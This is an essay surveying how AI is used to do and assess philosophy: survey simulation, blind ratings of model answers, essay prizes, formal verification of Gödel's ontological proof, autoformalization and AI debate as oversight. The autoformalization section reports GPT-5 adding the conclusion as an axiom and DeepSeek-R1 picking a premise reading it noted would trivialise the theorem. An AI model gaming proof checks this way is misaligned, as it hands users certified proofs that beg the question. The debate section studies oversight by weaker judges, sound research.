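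The model's average rating differed from the human average by 8.4 points per statement for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For physicists, the two averages were 0.3 points apart on "Electrons exist" and almost 25 points apart on a statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and doesn't reveal an underlying order of nature. As in the real survey, the simulated physicists were more realist than the simulated philosophers, but the gap was 2.3 points instead of 4.3.

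Averages can match even when individual answers don't. If half of a group answers 0 and the other half answers 100, a model that always answers 50 will match the group's average without agreeing with anyone in it. The mismatch here was milder. The human ratings of a statement were usually spread fairly evenly or piled up at one end of the scale, while the model's ratings formed a single hump. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was on average 12 to 15 points smaller for the model's ratings. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match between a person and that person's simulation can be poor.

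The researchers also report that the simulated people were more coherent than the real ones, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5 for philosophers. They calculated coherence by reversing each respondent's ratings of the instrumentalist statements, then subtracting the spread of all that respondent's ratings from 50, the largest spread possible. A committed realist who answers 100 to every realist statement and 0 to every instrumentalist one gets the top score, but so does someone who answers 50 to everything. A model that avoids extreme answers can therefore score high on coherence without having a definite view.

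Pizzochero and Dellaferrera present their method mainly as an aid to survey research, where researchers could try out a questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying people to answer it. The method shows much less about philosophical ability, because the model never had to defend realism, answer an objection or explain its ratings. Agreement among philosophers is also weak evidence of truth, so a perfect copy of their opinions would be no better as evidence.

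### Where an answer key can come from

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers. MMLU, widely used and dating from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including philosophy, formal logic and moral disputes, taken largely from practice exams and similar material. A typical philosophy question is about what some philosopher held, so the stored answer comes from books. Another part of MMLU describes two actions and requires the model to say which is clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020", so the stored answer comes from what people think.

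BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tasks, includes short stories about causation, each with a question about how a typical person would judge it. The answer key is based on what most people said in published experiments. Vervoort and Nikolaev similarly marked chatbots' answers about neuron diagrams against intuitive verdicts.

None of these tests' answer keys contains the answer to an open philosophical question. A model that gets full marks knows the literature, follows simple logic and predicts common judgements. A good philosopher needs most of these abilities, but a well-prepared undergraduate could have them all without ever having written a good argument.

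Planted errors would make a more useful answer key. A researcher could take a valid argument, such as the longer one about what Ann has a choice about, and alter one step so that "necessarily" applies to the wrong part of the sentence. Models and referees could then search for the mistake, and the researcher would already know where it was. If she wrote some of the flawed versions plainly and had a model polish the others, the difference in how many mistakes the referees missed would show how much good prose weakens their judgement. This wouldn't work for false premises about free will or morality, because the researcher would have to know which premises are false.

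### Sixteen readers over three years

Meng, Ye and colleagues tested quality more directly in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025). From 2023 to 2025 they followed 16 people in philosophy, including four professors and nine people who were students at the start. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate a human from a machine. Eleven other professors each answered one randomly drawn question, and the then-current version of OpenAI's GPT answered them all. The participants then rated the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality, using a scale they had designed together.

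| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six measures. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 to 3.6). It led 4.4 to 3.9 on rigour and 4.1 to 3.7 on depth.

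These figures come from a November 2025 preprint that describes its data analysis as ongoing and gives no significance tests. The professors' average rests on eleven answers a year, so one score of 2 instead of 4 would lower it by 0.18. Participants received 40 yuan a year, less than six US dollars, so the professors had little financial reason to do their best work. The model answered every question, but each professor answered only one, so the two averages may cover questions of different difficulty.

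The professors' scores rose by 0.46 over the three years, although the same eleven people wrote the answers. They may have got better at the task, but it's at least as likely that the questions got easier or the raters became more generous. If the model's scores rose by the same amount for the same reason, the remaining improvement is $1.50 - 0.46 = 1.04$ points, which is still large on a five-point scale. I wouldn't be surprised if a bigger study confirmed the trend, but the 2025 lead is much less certain.

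Raters who have used ChatGPT for two years may recognise its prose even when the authors' names are hidden, and the procedure as described didn't include asking them which answers they thought were the machine's. Even the accuracy ratings are opinions. Students were judging professors, and a reader who doesn't know a topic well may rate a smooth account of it as more accurate than a correct but awkward one.

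### What the same people said in interviews

Meng and colleagues also interviewed the participants every year. In 2023 most of them resisted the idea of using AI in philosophy, and one professor called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 many used AI to gather definitions or find literature. In 2025 they praised its command of formal logic but were firmer than before in denying that it could think philosophically. One said that philosophy grows out of living in the world, and that a model "has no real philosophical problems" because it has no world.

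A later version of the study, with partly different authors, appeared in a 2026 workshop volume. The study's main finding, as quoted by Weinberg (2026) in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, was that participants "sharpened the boundaries they drew around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking" as they came to recognise the models' formal competence. Yet in the blind ratings they credited the models with the kind of originality they denied them in interviews.

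*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* reports earlier interviews with 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments. Those with little experience of the technology tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some had found it easy to get models to contradict themselves within a session. Others complained that the models made corrections that sounded good but missed the point, forgot earlier conversations, and never asked questions. Developers could fix all of these faults, and users could check whether they had, but no answer written by a model could satisfy someone who requires it to have lived in the world.

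### Two competitions

The AI Philosophy Competition, run by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore, asks more experienced judges to assess longer work. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. A model had to generate most of each essay, though people could guide it, and entrants had to submit a report on how they produced each one. The twelve judges named in the announcement include David Chalmers and Herman Cappelen, who disagree about whether philosophers have made much progress. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

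A strong winner would show what somebody could get out of a model in the autumn of 2026, but not how often models write good philosophy, because entrants can generate many essays and submit only the best. If the quality of a model's essays follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. An entrant whose ranking of those essays has a correlation of only 0.5 with the judges' would still gain about 1.25 standard deviations by submitting her favourite, so part of the credit would belong to her taste.

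The methodology reports could help separate the two contributions if entrants state how many drafts they discarded and who chose among them. The reports could also show whether the winning method only compensates for a weakness that the next generation of models won't have. But the competition has no human-written essays for comparison, and the judges know that models wrote most of what they are reading. If the judges score independently, publishing all the scores would help. Close agreement among people with such different views would suggest that they were responding to more than their own opinions, though they could still be responding to style.

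*A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email complaining about the contest's rules, which Daily Nous received before the deadline. The email claimed to come from an autonomous AI agent called Clips, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent had reportedly finished an essay of about 2,300 words but couldn't enter it, because every entry needs a "human custodian" who gives a real name and email address. According to the email, the contest can therefore show only what an AI does "when a human vouches". Weinberg wondered whether the email was a prank.

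The custodian rule by itself is harmless, whoever wrote the email, because a person who only uploads a file doesn't change the essay. But a custodian who reads ten essays and agrees to vouch for one has made a selection, and the methodology report should include that. According to the emailed note about Clips's essay, the model wrote it in a single session and no human supplied any premises. If that is true, the essay would be better evidence of what the model does unaided than a prize-winning essay that somebody picked from hundreds.

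The Marc Sanders Foundation is trying a different design (Weinberg 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). It will offer a one-time prize for essays that may use AI assistance of a kind not permitted for its usual prize for an essay in the philosophy of mind. Each prize is worth $20,000, and both winning essays will appear in the journal *Analytic Philosophy*. Authors competing for the new prize must remove anything that would reveal their identity, whether they used a model, or which one, but they are trusted to disclose their use of AI and their prompts.

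The new prize allows AI but doesn't require it, so some entries may be written without it, and the judges won't know which. If the foundation later published every entry's ranking and its author's disclosure of AI use, readers could see whether blind judges ranked the assisted essays higher. Readers will learn very little from the two winning essays alone, because even if AI made no difference and the two competitions attracted equally good authors, the assisted winner would be the better essay about half the time.

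Authors also choose which prize to enter, so the traditional prize may attract better essays just because the best philosophers of mind avoid AI, if they do. The rules count any contribution to an argument, distinction, objection or piece of evidence as assistance, so one assisted author may have taken a single objection from a model and another almost the whole paper. An experiment could avoid the self-selection by randomly assigning authors to work with or without AI, but few philosophers would let chance decide how they work for months, even for $20,000.

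Weinberg lists the prize among several recent efforts to produce and assess philosophical work with AI, including a study of AI's philosophical skills that Daily Nous covered on 25 September 2026.

### Are philosophers moving the goalposts?

Weinberg gives two readings of the three-year study. One is that the participants were defensively moving the goalposts. The other, which the researchers prefer, is that long contact with AI led philosophers to rethink what their subject involves. He suspects there is some truth in both.

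The case for bias starts with how the participants responded to their own ratings. They had designed the scale themselves and chosen questions that they expected to expose a machine. When the machine did well, they said that real philosophy required something else, rather than concluding that it was better at philosophy than they had thought. People whose training and careers depend on being good at philosophy have an obvious motive for this, and irrelevant factors such as the order of examples can influence philosophers' judgements. The new requirements also seem to apply only to machines. One participant said that true profundity lies in questioning what seems self-evident, but many respectable journal articles work entirely within an accepted framework and still count as philosophy.

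The case for legitimate learning is that the old scale was made for human writers. A student who can explain Kant clearly, organise an argument and anticipate an objection has usually understood something, because these things are hard to do without understanding. Clear and coherent writing was therefore a fairly good sign of understanding, but it may no longer be one once a model can write that way about anything, and a sensible reader will look for a better sign. Philosophers similarly had good reason to give up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief after Gettier published counterexamples to it.

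Philosophers could see the problem in Gettier's cases without knowing who had thought of them. Participants in the study rated the machine's answers highly when the authors' names were hidden, but in interviews, when they knew they were discussing a machine, they denied that it was doing philosophy. This difference supports the charge of bias, unless the participants drew on something in the interviews that the blind test had left out.

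One participant attacked a model's argument about free will by trying to derive an absurd conclusion from it. He complained that the model either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The blind test couldn't have detected this, because the researchers started a new session after each question and nobody pressed the model on its answers. It is reasonable to expect philosophers to defend their arguments against objections, and researchers could test this by sending the same objections to professors and models, then having people rate the replies without knowing who wrote them.

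The complaint about originality is harder to defend, because participants also rated originality and the model scored slightly higher. With so few human answers, a lead of 0.2 doesn't show that the model was more original, but it does count against the claim that readers can easily see that it wasn't. A defender could reply that the raters are poor judges of originality, since an idea that seems new to a student may have been published decades ago. That is a good reason to have specialists search the literature, but it casts as much doubt on what participants said in the interviews as on their ratings.

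Someone who thinks a philosopher must have lived experience can, without contradiction, give a machine's essay top marks and still deny that the machine is a philosopher. Kaufman, who thinks a philosophical work expresses its author's outlook and history, holds a view of this kind. Blind ratings don't refute this view, but it gives no reason to think that the essay's argument is bad.

Philosophers who want to show that a new standard isn't just a way to exclude machine-written work can write it down before the next test and apply it to human work too, with the authors' names hidden. If raters then find that only the human answers include criticism of their own premises, the old scale missed something. If raters see the difference only after learning who wrote each answer, they are using the standard to judge the author, and it can't help an editor decide whether a paper's argument works.

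## What formal proof can check in a philosophical argument

Part of judging an argument is checking whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and a proof assistant can do this without raters once the argument is formalised. Logicians have tested few philosophical arguments this way as thoroughly as the argument for God's existence that Kurt Gödel wrote down in 1970.

### Gödel's argument

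The argument is about what is possible and what is necessary. Logicians usually picture this with possible worlds. A statement is necessary in a world if it holds in every world that is possible from there, and possible if it holds in at least one of them. Gödel's central term is "positive property", which the axioms use without defining. The logician Dana Scott's version has five axioms:

1. Of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
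2. If a positive property necessarily brings another property with it, that other property is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive, where a God-like being is one that has every positive property.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

An essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily brings all its other properties with it. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something with that essence. The proof then takes four steps:

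1. Every positive property is one that something could have. A property that nothing could have would trivially bring every property with it, including its own opposite. By axiom 2 the opposite would be positive as well, which axiom 1 rules out. Since being God-like is positive, there could be a God-like being.
2. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Each property such a being has must be positive, since otherwise the opposite property would be positive and the being would have that one instead. By axiom 4 the property is also positive in every world possible from there, so every God-like being in those worlds has it too.
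3. By axiom 5, a God-like being has necessary existence. So in any world with a God-like being, there is necessarily a God-like being.
4. By step 1, some world that is possible from ours contains a God-like being, and by step 3 so does every world that is possible from that one. If ours is among them, there is a God-like being here, and by step 3 again there is necessarily one.

### What the machines established

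In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013), Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Scott's version of the proof into a language that automated provers can read. These programs search for proofs, whereas a proof assistant mainly checks them. The provers confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms. Another program built a small model in which all the axioms hold, which shows that they don't contradict one another.

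Gödel's own axioms contradict each other. His 1970 definition of an essence does not require the thing to have the property. A property that nothing could have therefore counts as an essence of everything, because it trivially entails every property. By axiom 5 and step 1, something in some possible world has necessary existence. So in every world that is possible from there, something has a property that nothing could have. That can be true only if no world is possible from there. But in such a world every statement is trivially necessary, so axiom 2 makes every property positive, which axiom 1 forbids.

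The automated prover Leo-II found this contradiction, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo presented it in 2016. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reproduces Gödel's two manuscript pages with the axioms responsible marked in blue. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, notes that the missing requirement appears in one of Gödel's earlier drafts, so he may have forgotten it.

Step 4 of the proof assumes that if another world is possible from ours, ours is possible from that one. Philosophers usually state the argument in a logic called S5, which assumes this and more. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) had Lean list every assumption behind each theorem, and the proof of Scott's conclusion uses no other assumption about possible worlds. The list covers only that proof, and another might assume less. But when logicians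 drop this assumption, a program finds a model in which Scott's axioms hold and his conclusion doesn't, so the argument needs it.

The axioms also imply something few people want, that every truth is a necessary truth. Suppose Ann signs her contract this morning. A God-like being then has the property of being such that Ann signs. By step 2, necessarily, every God-like being has that property. There is necessarily a God-like being, so Ann necessarily signs. The same reasoning works for any truth. Logicians call this modal collapse, because the difference between what is true and what has to be true disappears. The argument about determinism reached the same conclusion about Ann's signing through a fallacy, but here the conclusion follows from the premises.

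Jordan Howard Sobel had already derived the collapse in 1987, and the provers confirmed his result. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each proposed versions of the argument that avoid it, and *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) compares such versions by computer.

The provers showed that Scott's axioms and two-way possibility together imply both God's existence and the collapse, and that Gödel's 1970 axioms are inconsistent. They could not test whether the axioms are true or whether "positive" has a definite meaning, so these results don't settle whether God exists. One of the theories that Benzmüller translated into Lean reverses the assumptions about positive properties and derives, by the same reasoning, that an evil being necessarily exists.

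### One premise for God, and a paradox nobody had noticed

The philosopher Edward Zalta and several colleagues call this kind of work computational metaphysics. In 1991 he and Paul Oppenheimer reconstructed a much older argument by Anmselm of Canterbury, using three premises. Twenty years later they reported that Prover9, an automated theorem prover, had derived the conclusion from just one of them: if the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

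The shortcut depends on how their logic treats descriptions. "Something is greater than the F" counts as false if "the F" doesn't pick anything out. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist. By the premise, something greater than it is conceivable. So "the greatest conceivable thing" does pick something out, and nothing greater than that thing is conceivable. This is a contradiction, so the greatest conceivable thing exists.

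The shorter argument gives believers less than it seems to, because its remaining premise already excludes a sceptic who thinks "the greatest conceivable thing" refers to nothing. In this logic, if the sceptic is right, "the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist" is true and "something greater than it is conceivable" is false, which makes the premise false. The premise was just as strong in the original argument, and removing the other two made that easier to see.

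Zalta was less pleased with a result about his own theory of abstract objects, such as numbers and fictional characters. In this theory, Sherlock Holmes "encodes" living in London, meaning that it is part of his description, though he doesn't live there as a person does. For any collection of properties, the theory supplies an abstract object that encodes exactly those. This leads to a contradiction if "encoding a property that one doesn't have" is itself a property, because there would then be an object that encodes only that property. If the object has the property, it must encode a property it lacks, and since this is the only one it encodes, it lacks it. If the object lacks the property, it encodes a property it lacks, and so has it. Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves has the same structure.

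Zalta knew of this danger, and the theory's grammar banned such properties. In 2017 Daniel Kirchner was translating the theory into Isabelle when he found that the grammar still allowed one if the forbidden part was hidden inside a phrase of the form "the thing that ...". Zalta then revised the theory. He had worked on it for more than thirty years without noticing the mistake, and other readers could easily have kept missing it too.

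### What a valid proof commits people to

Moral and political philosophers have also had theorems checked, most famously Kenneth Arrow's. Suppose a finite group has to rank at least three options on the basis of its members' own rankings. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the members' rankings are.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
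- How the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member's preferences always decide the result.

In 2009 Tobias Nipkow published two proofs of the theorem that he had checked in Isabelle, along with gaps he had found in the literature. Nobody needs to read those proofs again to know that the four conditions conflict. But the theorem doesn't determine which of them a fair society should give up. One defensible choice is to drop the third and let members award points to each option, although an option with no chance of winning can then affect which of the others comes first. Somebody who expects people's views to fall on a single left-to-right scale might drop the first instead, since majority voting then works well.

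Readers of any valid argument face a choice of this kind. A formal proof that premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ entail a conclusion $C$ shows that $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and the denial of $C$ cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. So a compatibilist can accept that the longer argument about Ann is valid and take that as a reason to reject one of its premises.

### How small doubts add up

Most readers neither accept nor reject a premise outright. They think it is fairly likely. If the argument is valid, their doubts put a limit on how improbable the conclusion can be:

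$$P(\text{not } C) \le P(\text{not } A_1) + P(\text{not } A_2) + \dots + P(\text{not } A_n).$$

Whenever the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false too. The chance that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the chances that each is false, so the chance that the conclusion is false can't exceed that sum either. The philosopher Ernest Adams made this result well known.

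The argument about Ann has four premises. If a reader gives each a probability of 0.9, the argument guarantees the conclusion a probability of at least 0.6, because the four 0.1 chances of error can add up to 0.4. The probability is exactly 0.6 when no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. If the premises are independent, the minimum rises slightly, to $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. With ten premises at 0.9, the minimum without assuming independence is zero. The conclusion may still be probable when the minimum is low, because it may be true for reasons outside the argument. The first premise of the argument about Ann is close to a definition of determinism. If the reader is certain of it and gives the other three 0.9, the minimum rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

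The bound also limits how confident someone who doubts the conclusion can be in the premises. If she gives modal collapse a probability of 1%, the probabilities she gives to the falsehood of each of Scott's five axioms, and of the assumption that relative possibility between worlds is symmetric, must add up to at least 0.99. Divided equally, that is about 0.17 each, so the bound allows her to give each of the six a probability of 0.83 and still be almost certain that they aren't all true. An author who defends each premise well, but separately, can therefore make the whole argument seem much stronger than it is.

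### Pensatura

In 2023, Clay and Ontiveros argued for AI tools that would assist philosophers. They are now building a system, Pensatura, to do the philosophy itself. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) calls its aim "philosophy on demand". Pensatura is meant to give answers that would challenge the best philosophers, quickly enough to help with decisions such as how much authority an AI laboratory should give a research system.

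The builders say they have a working prototype that coordinates many AI tasks to look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections, and that keeps the results for later inquiries. The record lists each argument's premises and, separately, a claim about how they support the conclusion, so someone can object to that claim without disputing any premise. It also keeps rival readings of an author and distinguishes what the author argued from later improvements. Lean checks the arguments that have a formal version, and the system also has some machinery for assessing probabilities. So far it covers only philosophical questions about AI research, and it already uses about two billion tokens a day.

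These are the builders' own claims, and Clay is still asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success. Weinberg, who introduced Clay's post, says the project would be fascinating if it came close to working, but doubts its assumption that the point of philosophy is to get answers.

Recording the premises is useful even for people who share that doubt. Suppose two earlier inquiries each reached a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.6, and a new inquiry uses both conclusions as premises. If the record kept only those conclusions, a valid argument from them would guarantee its own conclusion a probability of only 0.2. But if the record shows that both follow from the same four premises, each with a probability of 0.9, then anything that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.6. For arguments that aren't valid, it helps to record a separate claim about how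 strongly the premises support the conclusion. If the premises have a joint probability of at least 0.6 and the conclusion is 90% likely given them, its probability is at least $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$.

Someone still has to assign a probability to each premise. If a model assigns 0.9 because the premise sounds right, any error in that number carries through to every conclusion that depends on it. Stating the result as a precise figure may even make it more convincing than the same judgement in ordinary words.

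### Getting from prose to formulas

Benzmüller and Zalta spent years translating a few arguments by hand. A system that writes thousands of arguments would need models to do the translating, and researchers have mostly tested how well models do this on material that is easier than philosophy.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 logic problems to the 2025 models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem stated premises in English and asked whether a conclusion followed. When the models translated a problem and proved the result in a single step, Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the files, and the researchers found no sign of systematic cheating. Most of the wrong answers came with a faithful translation.

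The results were worse when the researchers settled the translation first and asked for the proof in a second step. GPT-5 invented axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, or about 12%. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof even though it begs the question, but comparing the two steps reveals the added axiom. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were harder to catch because they happened during translation. For one problem, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and then adopted that reading. In another, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model checking the translations did not flag the error.

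Letting models revise a formal translation doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), models translated a logic textbook into code. Those that could keep revising produced more code that compiled, but not a larger number of correct translations. The compiler's feedback apparently helped them fix only syntax errors.

Ordinary arguments are messier than logic problems because people leave many of their premises unstated. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, had models turn newspaper debates, entries from debating handbooks and similar texts into lists of premises with a conclusion. On average, about 41% of the premises in the finished versions were missing from the original text. Models that were only asked for a valid version produced one between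 39% and 81% of the time. The researchers then built a loop in which a model translates its version into logic, a solver tests whether it is valid, and the model tries again if it fails. Every version this loop produced was valid.

That 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the loop normally continues until the solver accepts the result. An older system also scored 100%, but a model that compared the two systems' versions judged the older system's more faithful to the original only 21% of the time, excluding ties. A human check found that this model's judgments were 89.5% accurate and that translating a finished list of premises into logic was 99% accurate. So for everyday arguments, translating the premises into formal language may now be easier than deciding what the author's premises are.

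The closest test on real philosophy suggests the same. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) started with a model's reconstructions of arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on ethics. Expert reviewers rejected about a third of the reconstructions because the paraphrase was unfaithful to the text, or because the premises didn't justify the conclusion or made it trivial. Twelve models then had to supply either the conclusion or the premises of the remaining arguments. They scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the reference answer a model found with how much of its own answer matched the reference.

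Those scores probably understate the models' ability. Telling a model how many premises to find raised its score considerably, and five newer models all scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when the researchers picked the best instructions for each. No humans took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the scores, and sometimes raised them, presumably because the models already knew these famous arguments. The scores may therefore not show how the models would do with a new argument, which is what an editor would want to know. The test also stopped at premises in English, so the scores don't include any errors that translating them into Lean might add.

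Translation is much safer when the original is already formal, because it can then be checked in ways that a translation from English can't. Claude helped Benzmüller move his and Scott's work from Isabelle to Lean, and a program then compared all 548 pairs of statements and found them identical in structure. The formal language Benzmüller used has names for individual worlds, which Gödel's modal language lacks, so a proof in it might establish something that doesn't follow in modal logic. Benzmüller checked for this and found that every statement he and Scott had proved has a proof without such names.

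### Ambiguity, cases, explanations and texts

Even a careful translator can hide a fallacy. With $D$ for acting on one's own desires and $S$ for being selfish, the argument for psychological egoism becomes

$$\forall x\, D(x), \qquad \forall x\,(D(x) \to S(x)), \qquad \text{so} \quad \forall x\, S(x).$$

Lean would accept this, even though "own desires" changes its meaning between the premises. If $D$ means acting on any desire one happens to have, the second premise is false, as Butler's reply implies. If $D$ means acting on a desire for one's own benefit, the first premise is false. The proof would fail if a translator used a different symbol for each meaning, but with a single symbol, Lean certifies a bad argument as valid. The formal version still helps a reader who knows to give each symbol one meaning throughout and then ask whether all the premises are true.

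When an argument depends on a verdict about a case, the logic is often trivial. Gettier argues, roughly, that if knowledge is justified true belief, then Maria knows who will get the job, but she doesn't, so knowledge is something else. Lean can check that in a moment, but the interesting part is the claim that Maria doesn't know. The same is true of an ethical argument whose premise is that pushing someone in front of a trolley is wrong. Formalising these arguments still identifies the verdict they depend on, so researchers can test how stable it is.

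Arguments to the best explanation aren't valid. A scientific realist might argue that experiments with electrons come out as predicted, that the best explanation is that electrons exist, and that electrons therefore exist. An instrumentalist can accept both premises and reject the conclusion, because the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. Ryu and colleagues follow a standard recommendation for such arguments and add a linking premise, which says that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. This makes the argument valid, but adding such a premise would make any argument valid.

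*ReviewScore* (2025), which describes a system that reconstructs objections in peer reviews in a similar way, notes that premises added to make an argument valid are often trivially true. Here the added premise is the only thing the realist and the instrumentalist disagree about, so a checker that skipped it as trivial would miss the dispute. If the two original premises each have a probability of 0.95 and the added premise has a probability of 0.6, the argument guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5, and most of the doubt comes from the added premise.

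Finally, whether a proof works can depend on what an author meant. Gödel's first axiom in the manuscript says that the combination of two positive properties is positive, and a footnote extends this to "any number of summands". It is unclear whether that includes zero. Benzmüller and Scott had left open whether certain versions of the argument still work if one world can be possible relative to another without the reverse being true. If the footnote covers an empty collection of properties, they do, and the proof is short. In a world without a God-like being, the axiom would make that absence count as positive. Benzmüller thinks this settles the questions "too cheaply to convince", so he reads the footnote as requiring at least two different properties. The arguments still work on that reading, although one version needs a further change to avoid implying that a God-like being is impossible.

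His reading makes Gödel's argument more sensible, but the historical evidence doesn't clearly favour it. A similar axiom in Gödel's notes from the early 1950s also lacks the restriction. Lean and Isabelle can work out what follows from each reading. Finding out which one Gödel had in mind requires going back to his papers, which may not contain the answer.

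## Debate between models and chains of judges

A proof assistant can confirm that the conclusion about Ann follows from its premises, but someone still has to judge whether the premises are true. If a model wrote the argument, the judge may be worse than the model at spotting errors in it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed helping the judge by having a second model argue the other side.

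### How a debate works

1. The organisers choose a question with two opposed answers and assign one answer to each of two equally capable models.
2. Both models write an argument, read the other's and reply, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
4. The model that defended this answer wins. In training, the win is its reward.

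Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A debater with a false answer has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to find one mistake that the judge can check. If this is right, defending the truth is the easiest way to win the judge's approval.

Language models were too weak in 2018 to test debate, so the three researchers tried it on toy problems. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes one in which two models saw a picture of a 5. One claimed it was a 5 and the other a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker judge. After six rounds, the judge named the digit correctly 89% of the time, compared with about 59% when it saw random pixels.

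Two models could debate one premise of the longer argument about Ann, such as the claim that if she has no choice about each of several facts, she also has no choice about whatever they jointly entail. One model would have to defend the claim and the other would have to deny it.

- The first model gives an example. Ann has no choice about having been born in 1990, or about the year now being 2026. Together these facts entail that she is over thirty, and she has no choice about that either.
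- The second model describes a coin that Ann is holding and doesn't toss. She has no choice about its not landing heads, because nothing she could do would make it land heads. The same goes for tails. Together these two facts entail that she doesn't toss the coin, since a tossed coin lands one way or the other. But she does have a choice about whether to toss it.
- The first model replies that Ann has no choice about each fact separately, but does have a choice about the two taken together. The argument about determinism can avoid the problem by speaking of the past and the laws taken together.
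- The second model answers that this may rescue the argument, but the question was about each fact.

The judge should pick "no." She may never have thought of the coin example, which comes from a 1996 article by Thomas McKay and David Johnson, but she can see that it works. She has also learned how to state the premise more carefully.

If the question had been whether determinism rules out free will, the models would have had to keep debating. They would soon have reached either the repaired premise or the claim that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together. Philosophers have argued about both for decades, and the judge would have had no example like the coin to check.

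### Experiments with known answers

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two models a science-fiction story and a question about it, with one right and one wrong answer. The judges couldn't see the story, but a program showed them which of the models' quotations really came from it.

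| Judge | No help | One model arguing for an assigned answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also had the models write several drafts and present the most persuasive one. This made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when a single model argued without an opponent. So selecting for persuasiveness may do less harm if an equally persuasive opponent can object. However, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth gave models less of an advantage than it gave humans, and suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

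The debaters in the story experiment had evidence that the judges lacked, so much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. A philosopher who judges an argument about free will can usually read everything that matters to it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a situation more like hers. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

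The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that one critique helped about as much as a longer exchange, so an editor who wanted to try this on a paper could start with a single critical report. She could find out whether the critic is better than the referees by testing both on arguments with planted errors.

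Results with human judges are positive but modest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser didn't help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific topics and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after a debate, and fell slightly when people heard from only one adviser. Since 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing, some of the improvement could have come from people who became less sure of a mistake and then guessed.

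Models did worse as judges. With no beliefs planted in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48%. This matters for using debate in training, where a model would have to do most of the judging.

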